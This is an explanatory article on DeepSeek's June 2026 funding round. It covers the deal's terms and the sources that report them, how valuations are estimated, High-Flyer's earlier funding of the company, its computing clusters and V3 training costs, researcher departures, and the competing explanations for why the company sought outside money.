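# DeepSeek's first outside funding round, June 2026

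## The company, the deal in outline and how its terms are known

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer in Hangzhou, China. In June 2026 it closed its first funding round with outside investors, raising about 51 billion yuan (over $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion yuan of that and kept control of the company. The largest outside backers were the internet group Tencent, with about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL, with about 5 billion. The commercial investors received no voting rights, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relayed a report by the technology news site The Information. A state vehicle, China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund), did receive voting rights.

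### DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

DeepSeek's main operating company dates from July 2023. It became known worldwide in early 2025 through two models: V3, a general-purpose language model, and R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run their trained parameters. They won praise in Silicon Valley and, as Reuters put it, challenged American assumptions about what Chinese developers could do. DeepSeek released a preview of its next large model, V4, in April 2026.

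Liang, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, keeps a low profile. The Hurun rich list of October 2026 put the fortune of Liang, then 41, at 280 billion yuan, the seventh largest in China, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), an article on a Hangzhou news site. Much of that fortune is presumably his stake in DeepSeek, which had no market price before the June deal.

He made his earlier money with High-Flyer, a group of quantitative hedge funds, which trade securities using mathematical models. High-Flyer had more than 100 billion yuan under management in 2021 and funded DeepSeek before 2026, which is why the round surprised people. In *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, Gordon (2026) even wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek "doesn't really need external funds".

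### How a company sells part of itself

A company can raise money by selling new shares to investors. The cash goes to the company, not to the existing owners, who keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company because there are more shares in total.

Lantern is an invented firm that its founder owns outright. The founder and some investors agree that it is worth 900 million yuan before the investment, which is its pre-money valuation. The investors then pay Lantern 100 million yuan for new shares. That cash adds to what the firm already had, so its post-money valuation is 1,000 million yuan, and the investors own 10% of the firm. The founder's share falls from 100% to 90%, which is called dilution. On the day, the founder's stake is still worth 900 million yuan, but the founder has given up a tenth of any future profit and, ordinarily, a tenth of the votes.

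Anyone can also calculate a company's post-money valuation by dividing the amount invested by the stake it bought. If 100 million yuan bought 10% of Lantern, the company was valued at 1 billion yuan. Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's valuation comes from this kind of calculation.

Registered capital is the nominal capital that a Chinese company enters in the public company registry, and its division among the owners shows their percentage stakes. The amount has little to do with what the owners paid. Suppose Lantern has registered capital of 9 million yuan before investors put in 100 million. It registers 1 million of their money as new capital in their name, which gives them 10% of the new total of 10 million, and books the other 99 million as a reserve. The registry would show their 10% stake but not the 100 million yuan they paid for it.

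Now suppose that Lantern's founder wants the money without giving new investors a say at shareholder meetings. Two investors pay 60 million and 40 million yuan into a limited partnership, which buys the 10%. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions, while the limited partners supply money without managing. If the founder's own company is the general partner, the founder votes the partnership's 10% as well as the original 90%. The investor who paid 60 million has a look-through stake of 6% in Lantern (60% of the partnership's 10%), which carries a claim on 6% of the value but no vote. The deal can also include a lock-up, a period of, for instance, five years in which the investor may not sell.

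DeepSeek's commercial investors are in much the same position as Lantern's. They put their money into Hangzhou Chengli (杭州程砺), a limited partnership formed in mid-May 2026 that holds their shares. Liang owns 99% of its general partner, Hangzhou Chengce (杭州程策).

### Where the terms come from

DeepSeek has published no terms for the round. *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, noted that the company was still giving no clear answer about its investment vehicles in November 2026, when the platform for a second, larger round appeared in the registry. Outsiders have to rely on journalists' anonymous sources, the company registry, filings by listed companies that invested indirectly, and a leaked transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors.

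Unnamed sources gave the earliest and fullest account. The Information cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. The Wall Street Journal also cited people with knowledge of the matter, according to AFP's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* (2026), and Reuters and Bloomberg have used similar sources. People close to a deal can describe contract clauses that never become public, and the five-year lock-up is known only from such people. However, the articles far outnumber the sources behind them. Reuters could not verify The Information's report when repeating it, and five weeks later Gordon was still crediting The Information for the lock-up and the lack of voting rights.

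These sources also differ on the post-money valuation. One source in Jiang (2026), a South China Morning Post article titled *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, put it at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion). The Information's "more than $50 billion" is compatible with that figure only because it is so loose.

The company registry covers fewer of the deal's terms than unnamed sources do, but it is much more reliable. On 15 July the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported a change in DeepSeek's entry, in an article available as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Registered capital had risen to 16.4475 million yuan. Hangzhou Chengli now held about 8.52% of the company and the national AI fund about 0.28%. The partners in Hangzhou Chengli matched the investors whom the newspaper's sources had named in June,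 and Tencent held over 33% of the partnership. The registry therefore shows, independently of unnamed sources, that commercial investors came in through a partnership while the state fund bought its shares directly. It doesn't include the price, and it can't confirm a lock-up or a side agreement about votes.

The price comes from filings by three companies listed on the Shenzhen exchange, Anhui Korrun (luggage), By-Health (dietary supplements) and Andon Health (medical devices). They had put money into funds that bought into Hangzhou Chengli, and in July 2026 each disclosed what it had paid and the size of its look-through stake. A listed company is accountable for its disclosures in a way that an unnamed source is not. When Korrun's share price jumped that month, its board declared in 开润股份's *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026) that nothing it had disclosed earlier needed correcting, and guaranteed that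 the announcement was true, accurate and complete.

The three filings seem to contradict one another, but rounding can account for all of the differences. *DeepSeek估值到底多少？* (开润股份资讯, 2026), a repost of a Shanghai Securities News article, divided each company's payment by its stake and got valuations as much as 32 billion yuan apart. By-Health gave its stake as 0.04%, which could stand for anything from 0.035% to 0.045%, and dividing by a number that small makes the valuation very sensitive to rounding. The last column below shows the valuations that each rounded stake allows.

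| Listed company | Paid (million yuan) | Look-through stake | Implied valuation (billion yuan) | Range that rounding allows (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhui Korrun | 40 | 0.0114% | 350.9 | 349–352 |
| By-Health | 130 | 0.04% | 325.0 | 289–371 |
| Andon Health | 750 | about 0.21% | 357.1 | 349–366 |

A valuation of about 350 billion yuan fits all three. Korrun's filing also allows a more precise estimate, because it gives figures for the whole fund through which Korrun invested. That fund, run by the venture firm Monolith, put 2.9 billion yuan into Hangzhou Chengli and got a look-through stake of 0.8265%, according to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026). Dividing the investment by the stake gives a valuation of 350.9 billion yuan, with almost no rounding error. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) converted the result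 to $52 billion. The figure of 400 billion yuan that circulated in June looks too high, because at that valuation Korrun's 40 million yuan would have bought 0.0100%.

Korrun's filings give DeepSeek's valuation but omit its assets, revenue and profit, which Korrun said were trade secrets.

Together, the registry and filings allow a rough check of the sums reported in the press. In June, *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (叶, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, repeated a list of contributions from earlier reports. The contributions from commercial outside investors on that list total 30 billion yuan. The same reporter's July article, *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026), gives the Monolith fund's share of the Hangzhou Chengli platform as 9.70%. If that share represents 2.9 billion yuan, Hangzhou Chengli took in 29.9 billion. The national AI fund's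 reported 980 million yuan for 0.28% also implies a valuation of 350 billion. The unnamed sources' figures for the outside money were therefore correct to within a rounding error.

The July entry shows no clear sign of Liang's own 20 billion yuan. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, 51 billion of new money should have bought about 14.5% of DeepSeek, but the new shareholders hold only 8.8% between them, which is what 31 billion would buy. Liang's direct stake fell from 34% to 31.01%, and that of Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership that already owned most of DeepSeek, fell from 66% to 60.19%. Both stakes shrank by the same factor, as they would if neither holder had bought new shares.

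He may have paid in earlier. The stakes imply that registered capital was about 15 million yuan just before the outside investors came in, up from 1 million in 2023, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), so his money could have come through at least one earlier increase. He could also have put money in without taking new shares. Either way, only press reports support the figure of 20 billion yuan, which is two-fifths of the headline sum.

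The transcript bears more on what Liang wanted from the deal than on what the contracts contain. It purports to record an online meeting he held with investors in May. Jiang's article offers some support, because a source in it described such a meeting and said that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities). But nobody has vouched for the transcript by name, as a company's board does for a filing, and readers cannot check whether the text is complete. It is a good lead on Liang's intentions but weak evidence for any figure.

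### Why the round has several closing dates

Reports may give the round's closing date as late May, mid-June or mid-July, because journalists have used "closed" for more than one stage of the deal. In a deal like this, the parties agree and sign, then the money moves, and at some point the company registers its new owners.

The earliest completion date reported for the round is the end of May, which 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek估值曝光* (2026) attributes to the Financial Times. Investors were committing money by then. Korrun's subsidiary signed its agreement to join the Monolith fund on 29 May, and the fund finished its registration by 2 June, according to Anhui Korrun's *Progress Announcement on Investment by Wholly-Owned Subsidiary with Professional Investment Institutions* (2026). But that agreement was with the fund, not DeepSeek, so it doesn't show when DeepSeek's own contracts became final.

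Mid-June is the best-supported date for the round. On 15 June the data service Tianyancha listed DeepSeek as raising about 51 billion yuan at a valuation near 400 billion yuan in a Series A round, a common label for a company's first large sale of shares. Tianyancha republishes government registry records, but this listing came from its funding news. National Business Daily checked the government registry on 18 June and found no change in DeepSeek's shareholders.

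The Information published its story late in the evening of 15 June in California, already 16 June in China, so the report carries two dates. Chinese newspapers followed within hours, with varying confidence. The 21st Century Business Herald wrote that DeepSeek had completed the round on 16 June, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek首轮融资完成，传梁文锋砸200亿“一票独大* (2026). The STAR Market Daily, which had spoken to several investment firms, said only that the round "may" be settled, in a piece 东方财富网 reposted as *DeepSeek首轮融资或落地 梁文锋个人出资约200亿元* (2026). NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) noted that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed anything, and judged the deal close to final.

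The ownership change entered the public record a month later, in the registry entry that the STAR Market Daily reported on 15 July. By that day the Monolith fund had invested all of its 2.9 billion yuan in Hangzhou Chengli, and on 16 July Andon Health announced that its investment had closed. June is therefore a reasonable date for the agreement, but it rests on unnamed sources, and the documents support only a July date.

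## How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek, 2023 to early 2026

Before the first round, DeepSeek ran on money that Liang and his partners had made by trading Chinese shares. It had almost no income of its own. The Information put its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025, the year it became famous. That implies 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan ($7 million).

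### How trading profits became research money

A hedge fund manager charges its clients a management fee, a small percentage of the assets it manages, even in years when the funds lose money. It also takes a performance fee, a share of any profit it makes for them. The partners who own the firm usually invest their own money in the funds too, and they keep the whole return on it.

High-Flyer may have earned more than $700 million in fees in 2025, according to an estimate by Li Minghong of the Shanghai fund firm E Tiger in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Li assumed a 1% management fee and a 20% performance fee. High-Flyer oversaw more than 70 billion yuan by then, and its funds returned an average of 56.6% that year. Li's figure is plausible. If the funds had grown to 70 billion yuan through returns alone, they would have started the year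 with about 45 billion and gained 25 billion. The performance fee on that gain would be 5 billion yuan and the management fee about half a billion, for a total near $800 million.

But around nine-tenths of that comes from performance fees. In a year when the funds made nothing, a 1% fee on 70 billion yuan would bring in 700 million yuan, or about $100 million, and High-Flyer would still have to pay its own staff out of it.

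The partners' own capital could matter as much as the fees. High-Flyer stopped taking outside money for its funds a few years ago, and Liang still owns most of the firm. Every 10 billion yuan the partners had in the funds would have grown by 5.7 billion in 2025, more than all the fees in Li's estimate.

In a May 2023 interview with Waves (暗涌), part of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, Liang said that High-Flyer was one of DeepSeek's funders and had an adequate research budget (Yu, 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*). He said High-Flyer also gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could change this if necessary. The Information, however, reported that DeepSeek relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth until the spring of 2026. Since Liang controlled both firms, the difference matters mainly to his partners at High-Flyer.

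### High-Flyer's uneven years

High-Flyer was a volatile source of research money. Xinmin Weekly (2025) counted it among the "four heavenly kings" of Chinese quantitative investing in 2021. It stopped accepting new money that November, and by December it was apologizing to clients for the worst losses in its history. In a statement that Bloomberg reported at the time, it said that its AI had chosen reasonable stocks but timed the trades badly, and that its models took on more risk when markets swung.

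In February 2023 the China Securities Journal reported that some products at High-Flyer and its large rivals had at one point fallen more than 20%, and that four High-Flyer funds launched in 2022 to follow popular industries had started poorly. A year later, after small companies' shares fell sharply, High-Flyer again wrote to clients to explain its results, according to New Straits Times' *Hedge Funds Struggle to Calm Investors* (2024). The table combines these reports with a February 2025 figure that a High-Flyer marketing employee gave to the Chinese press and Yicai Global (2025) relayed.

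| Period | Assets managed (billion yuan) | Reported returns |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | over 100 | – |
| September to December 2021 | about 90 in September, then falling | One fund lost 13% in three months while its index lost 1% |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | – | Four new industry funds returned between −17.4% and +1.2% |
| February 2025 | over 20 | – |
| Full year 2025 | over 70 (reported January 2026) | 56.6% on average |

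The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A 56.6% return turns 20 billion yuan into 31 billion, and a firm closed to outside money should not have added another 39 billion in a year. High-Flyer manages money through two registered companies, so the employee may have counted only part of the group. The Edge Singapore, in a profile of Liang, reported a smaller decline, of more than a third from a peak above $12 billion, which fits the later figure much better than the earlier one.

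In 2024 High-Flyer also dropped its market-neutral products, which bet against the wider market to cancel out its movements. Its main funds now hold shares and try to beat an index, so they rise and fall with the Chinese market. The change helped in 2025, when comparable Chinese funds returned 35% on average, but it tied DeepSeek's main source of money more closely to share prices.

High-Flyer was therefore in a slump when DeepSeek was founded in 2023. DeepSeek's early budget probably came more from profits High-Flyer had made before the slump than from profits made during it, and DeepSeek could use computers that High-Flyer had already bought.

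### The two Fire-Flyer clusters

High-Flyer had spent years collecting graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. Liang told Yu that it had about 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Its first supercomputer, Fire-Flyer 1, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Fire-Flyer 2, which followed in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs and cost 1 billion yuan. Yu reported that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023.

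Liang admitted that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play. One of his business partners told the Financial Times that Liang couldn't explain his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster beyond insisting that it would change the game (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The engineers kept the price down by accepting slower machines. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) explains that they bought the A100 as a plug-in card instead of in Nvidia's DGX servers, which connect eight chips through faster links. Each of their roughly 1,250 servers had about 83% of a DGX server's speed at 60% of its price. They also used a simpler network with 122 switches, where a DGX cluster of that size would have needed 1,320. They paid about half of what Nvidia's design would have cost overall,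 but had to write their own software to move data efficiently over the slower connections.

Once High-Flyer had bought the cluster, running it was cheap. Liang put electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware's cost per year, or 10 million yuan for Fire-Flyer 2. That looks a little low. At the 2,500 watts per server that An and colleagues give, and an assumed price of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost about 16 million yuan a year at full load, which is still small next to the purchase price. High-Flyer was also fortunate to have bought the cluster before the United States restricted sales of the A100 to China in October 2022.

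### What Liang said about venture capital and chips

Liang's two Waves interviews, from May 2023 and July 2024, are the best record of his views on outside money before the first round. He had given hardly any other interviews, as Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* noted after R1 came out.

In the first interview, Liang said he was talking to various possible funders and that many venture capital firms had doubts about paying for research. A venture fund has to repay its own investors within some years, so it needs a chance to sell its stake and wants products on the market early. Liang offered neither, since he planned to publish most of his results and did not intend to build applications first. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work, because basic research earns so little on what it costs.

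So in 2023 venture investors were turning DeepSeek down at least as much as it was turning them down. Later accounts tend to omit this. China AI Dispatch, a newsletter on the Chinese AI industry, wrote in July 2026 that Liang had said "directly and often" that he did not want outside money, and Xinmin Weekly attributed to him a motto about not relying on anyone else's capital. In the 2023 interview, he sounds more like a founder who had looked for backers and could manage without them. According to Caixin's *How China’s Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025), several Chinese quantitative funds ended up paying for AI work that the country's cautious venture investors avoided. One of them, Ubiquant, was also training large models from scratch.

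Liang was firmer in the second interview, in July 2024, which ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*. He said DeepSeek had no short-term financing plans. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. Asked whether a project of this kind needed bigger alliances and more investment, he answered that if money produced innovation, the large companies would already have monopolized it.

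Liang's remarks on efficiency explain why chips worried him so much. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that learning less from the same data doubled the requirement again. They therefore needed four times the computing power for an equal result, but could not freely buy the best chips. An investor's money would have done little about the export ban, and the investor would still have wanted a say in the company. Liang's answer made sense only as long as DeepSeek could afford all the chips it was able to get.

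### What the $5.6 million for V3 covered

The best-known figure about DeepSeek's spending makes self-funding look easier than it was. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the training cost of V3 as $5.576 million, which is the product of two numbers:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million

A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, almost all of the total. Extending the length of text that V3 could handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning of its answers took 5,000. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had made for China under the export rules. The cluster would need about 57 days to complete all the GPU-hours.

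The $2 is an assumed rental price. The hardware cost therefore includes only 57 days of notional rent, although somebody had to buy the cluster and keep it for the rest of the year. Renting those 2,048 chips for a full year at the same price would cost $36 million.

The technical report states that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Any failed attempts would fall under that exclusion, though the final run went smoothly. The formula doesn't include salaries. The total also leaves out the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

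The figure is probably about right for what it measures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates that V3 needed about 2.5 million GPU-hours, using formulas that predict computing needs from a model's size and training data. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. V3 still used relatively little computing for its performance. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed similarly or worse but needed 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, though the paper also mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

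The $5.6 million figure is not the cost of developing V3 or of running DeepSeek. Bloomberg treated it much like a development cost when it compared High-Flyer's $700 million in fees with a budget of under $6 million to develop the model. By that comparison, High-Flyer's fees from one good year would cover the development of more than 100 models like V3.

Any estimate of DeepSeek's total spending starts with a guess about its hardware. ChinaTalk reported chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess as more than 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. At $2 an hour each, renting 50,000 would cost about $880 million a year, more than 150 times the V3 figure. This is only an illustration, because Patel was guessing and owners pay less than renters over a chip's lifetime. But if he was even roughly right, DeepSeek's hardware was a serious expense for High-Flyer, and fees alone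 might not have covered it in an ordinary year.

### Staying self-funded after R1

DeepSeek took no outside money for more than a year after R1 made it famous in January 2025. Liang gave both of his interviews before R1, so they cover his policy but not how he answered particular investors afterwards.

Liang could afford to refuse outside investment because DeepSeek already had its computers and had no outside shareholders waiting to sell. High-Flyer did extremely well in 2025, which brought in new money, but when he refused investment early that year, the firm had just come through a difficult 2024. At that point he must have been relying mostly on wealth from earlier years.

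Because its only backer liked research, DeepSeek could also operate without sales targets, let staff use the training cluster without approval whenever they had an idea, and give away its model weights. Liang told Waves in 2024 that selling cloud services was not the main goal, and that DeepSeek priced its models slightly above cost without trying to win customers from rivals. Waves asked, as a venture investor might have, what would stop competitors from copying the models. Liang replied that any protection from secrecy would be temporary, and that the company's lasting advantage was its team.

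Self-funding could not put a price on the team's shares, which was therefore a serious weakness. Startup employees often accept shares or options as part of their pay, and an outside investment gives them a rough idea of what those are worth. Someone offered 0.01% of DeepSeek in 2025 could not know whether it was worth 1 million yuan or the 35 million that the first round's valuation later implied. Rivals were meanwhile using stock options and high valuations to lure DeepSeek's researchers away, according to reports that Gordon cites.

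High-Flyer also could not pay for computing on a much larger scale. By July 2026 DeepSeek was advertising for an engineer to help build a gigawatt-scale data center, China AI Dispatch reported. The servers of Fire-Flyer 2 drew about 3 megawatts, so the new site would use roughly 300 times as much power. Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund* pointed out that the first round raised more than half as much as the 80 billion yuan High-Flyer had under management. That comparison overstates what High-Flyer could spend on DeepSeek, because some of those assets belong to clients. The first round was worth about ten years of High-Flyer's fees at the level Li estimated for 2025.

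## Why DeepSeek sought outside money in spring 2026

In mid-April 2026 DeepSeek was looking for at least $300 million. Three weeks later it wanted up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion), and the valuation under discussion had risen from $10 billion to about $45 billion. The company did not comment on the early reports, so the explanations for its change of policy come mostly from other people, who have suggested that rivals were hiring away its researchers, that a new American model had alarmed Liang, and that DeepSeek's computing costs were outgrowing what High-Flyer could fund.

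### From $10 billion to $50 billion

In February 2025, a month after R1 came out, The Information had already reported that DeepSeek was considering raising outside money to pay for chips and servers, and that two Chinese state investors had approached the company. A DeepSeek insider dismissed this as a rumor (Xu, 2025, *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says*). An executive at the e-commerce group Alibaba denied a separate rumor that it would pay $1 billion for 10% of DeepSeek.

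The Information first reported that DeepSeek was in funding talks on 17 April 2026, citing five people. Two of them said it was seeking at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026) repeated those terms the same day. Five days later, The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks and that DeepSeek now wanted a valuation above $20 billion. One person gave the higher figure and attributed it to immense interest after the first conversations.

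By 24 April, the day DeepSeek released its V4 preview, several outlets had reported that Alibaba and Tencent were discussing a joint investment of $1.8 billion at a post-money valuation of $20 billion, according to Zhang (2026) in *DeepSeek Reportedly Initiates $20 Billion Valuation Funding Round*. Tencent proposed taking up to 20% of the company, more than that investment would have bought, Dataconomy (2026) reported, and Liang was reluctant to give up so much. He had been strengthening his own position, putting in fresh capital in April and raising his direct stake from about 1% to 34%, according to Yicai Global, as cited in The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*.

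Bloomberg's *China’s Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026) relayed a 6 May Financial Times report that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund was in talks to lead the round at a valuation of about $45 billion. This state fund, known as the Big Fund, had until then mostly financed chipmakers, and it did not end up leading the round. On 8 May The Information reported that Liang planned to invest the most and that the target was now up to 50 billion yuan. By 11 May Dataconomy had reported a valuation of up to $50 billion and said the national AI fund was negotiating to lead. CATL's interest became public on 22 May.

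The list of investors was nearly final by 4 June, when Reuters' *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek eyes $7.4 billion funding round* (2026) reported a post-money valuation of 350 to 400 billion yuan ($52 billion to $59 billion). The amounts under discussion for Liang, Tencent and CATL matched those later reported for the closed round. The national AI fund, the games company NetEase and the online retailer JD.com were in final talks, and two investment firms, IDG Capital and Monolith, were also likely to join. Reuters' sources spoke anonymously because the information was confidential, and warned that the terms could still change.

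Alibaba was missing from that list. It was still in the talks on 6 May, according to CnTechPost's *China's chip fund in talks to lead DeepSeek funding* (2026). Three days later, CoinEx's *DeepSeek's Financing Negotiation with Alibaba Falls Through* (2026) reported that the talks had collapsed. It said Alibaba wanted to use the investment to strengthen its own AI products, which it was building into apps such as the shopping service Taobao, and that this conflicted with DeepSeek's independence. The report is a weak source, an item on a cryptocurrency exchange's news feed, and Dataconomy still listed Alibaba as an interested party two days later. The reason is believable because Alibaba develops a competing family of models called Qwen, but Tencent also has its own models and it invested. Alibaba's absence from the round is much better established than the reason for it, since the investors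 in the July registry entry matched the names in the June reports.

### Researchers and the value of their options

On 16 April, the day before the first report of the talks, the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had hired Guo Daya from DeepSeek. He was at least the fourth well-known researcher to leave in about six months. The dates and new jobs below are from ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技).

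| Researcher | Known at DeepSeek for | New employer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | The V2 model | Xiaomi, as head of its MiMo AI lab | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek's first language model | Tencent's Hunyuan model team | Late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | Models that handle images as well as text | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving firm, as chief scientist | January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | R1 | ByteDance's Seed lab, as a leader of its work on AI agents | April 2026 |

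DeepSeek had lost few of its researchers. In *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*, techbuzzchina counted 25 departures over the company's whole history among the 391 people who had signed its 27 technical papers, or 6.4%. Of the 15 researchers whose names appeared most often on three of its main model papers, two had left. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 marks ten of nearly 300 contributors as former employees, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*.

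A headcount can understate the damage, though. If a few people have most of the important ideas, losing two of the top 15 is serious, and it also helps the rivals who hire them. Xiaomi has released models under Luo that beat DeepSeek's on several benchmarks, according to GMT Eight's *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026).

The reports about Guo's pay show what DeepSeek had to compete with. LatePost's unnamed sources said his package could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options, according to Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*. Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, publicly denied that Guo had a salary near 100 million yuan. He said everyone hired by Seed got the standard arrangement of cash plus options that employees earn gradually over four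 years, Yicai (2026) reported. Li's denial is on the record, unlike the original claim, but he denied only a salary of that size and special terms. A standard package can still be worth a great deal if it contains enough options.

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. Suppose Lantern, the invented firm, gives an engineer options on 10,000 shares at 10 yuan each. If the shares are worth 50 yuan when she uses the options, she gains 400,000 yuan. But until an outsider pays 50 yuan a share, that price is only the founder's opinion, and she can't easily compare her options with an offer from Tencent or Xiaomi, whose shares trade every day in Hong Kong.

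An unnamed industry insider quoted in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) said DeepSeek was probably raising money so that it could price its staff's options and let them cash out. The insider said the options depended entirely on internal valuations, and thought the company had left the fundraising "too late". Liu also cited industry estimates that rivals were offering at least double DeepSeek's pay.

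With an outside price, the engineer at Lantern knows roughly what her options are worth, but she still needs a buyer. That usually means waiting for the company to list on a stock exchange or buy back shares. DeepSeek's investors reportedly cannot sell for five years, so the round has not created much of a market for the staff either.

Liang apparently agreed with the insider about the problem. According to the leaked transcript of the May investor meeting in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026), he called losing his team the biggest risk DeepSeek had faced and said that the options staff received with the funding had largely removed that risk. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek granted, or at least promised, the options while it was still negotiating with investors. DeepSeek did not respond when 刘 asked about the transcript.

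By November, 凤凰网科技 had reported that important and long-serving employees had received substantial options. It also noted that the ownership records showed no obvious partnership for holding staff shares, so the plan's size is unknown. Few departures had come to light since the first round. The options may explain this, but Liang had also reportedly made investors promise not to hire his staff or back them in rival ventures. Those investors now included Tencent, which had hired Wang Bingxuan a few months earlier, but not ByteDance or Xiaomi, which remained free to recruit.

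### The Mythos account

The Information reported one explanation on 26 June, after the round had closed. It said Liang changed his mind because of Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic released as a preview in April. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Liang concluded that matching such models would take far more data and computing than he had planned for, according to a summary in The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026).

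Liang had reason to worry about the gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones. On 1 May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that V4 Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's new model, still trailed the best American models, according to chinacompany's *DeepSeek Made AI Cheap. Now It Needs Billions to Keep It Cheap*. Techbuzzchina cited a research firm's estimate that the gap averaged about seven months.

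But all the evidence that Mythos in particular changed his mind comes from three unnamed people "familiar with the CEO's thinking". They could be close colleagues, or investors repeating what Liang told them during the fundraising. He was trying to raise 50 billion yuan, so he had some incentive to describe the competition as frightening. 刘's long account of the May meeting covers Liang's views on computing, chips and the gap with the United States, but does not mention Mythos.

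The timing is also tight. The preview came out in April and the first report of talks appeared on the 17th, so Liang would have had at most sixteen days to study the news, drop a policy he had kept for nearly three years and start calling investors. He could have done it, because he controlled the company and many people wanted to invest. But if the February 2025 report of discussions about outside money was right, the subject had come up long before Mythos.

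Mythos makes more sense as a reason for enlarging the round once it was under way than as a reason for starting it. If Liang was convinced in early April that he needed vastly more money, it is odd that his original target was $300 million, less than half of what High-Flyer may have earned in fees the year before. The Information's report of 17 April, in the passages Parekh quotes in the newsletter *AI*, gives more ordinary reasons for seeking money: the wealth of the big technology companies, the cost of computing and the loss of researchers.

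### V4 and the computing bill

DeepSeek had planned to release V4 in February but postponed it several times, partly because its engineers spent a long time getting the model to run on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 23)* (2026) reported that market observers saw the delay, along with the departures, as a possible reason for the fundraising. But the V4 preview came out the day after Caixin's article, and the fundraising target kept growing, so the delay can't have mattered much for the final size of the round.

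The cost of running the new model probably mattered more. V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, compared with 671 billion for V3. A larger model normally costs more to train. Running the trained model, which developers call inference, adds a cost that grows with the number of users. A company with too few chips has to turn some users away, make them wait or charge them more.

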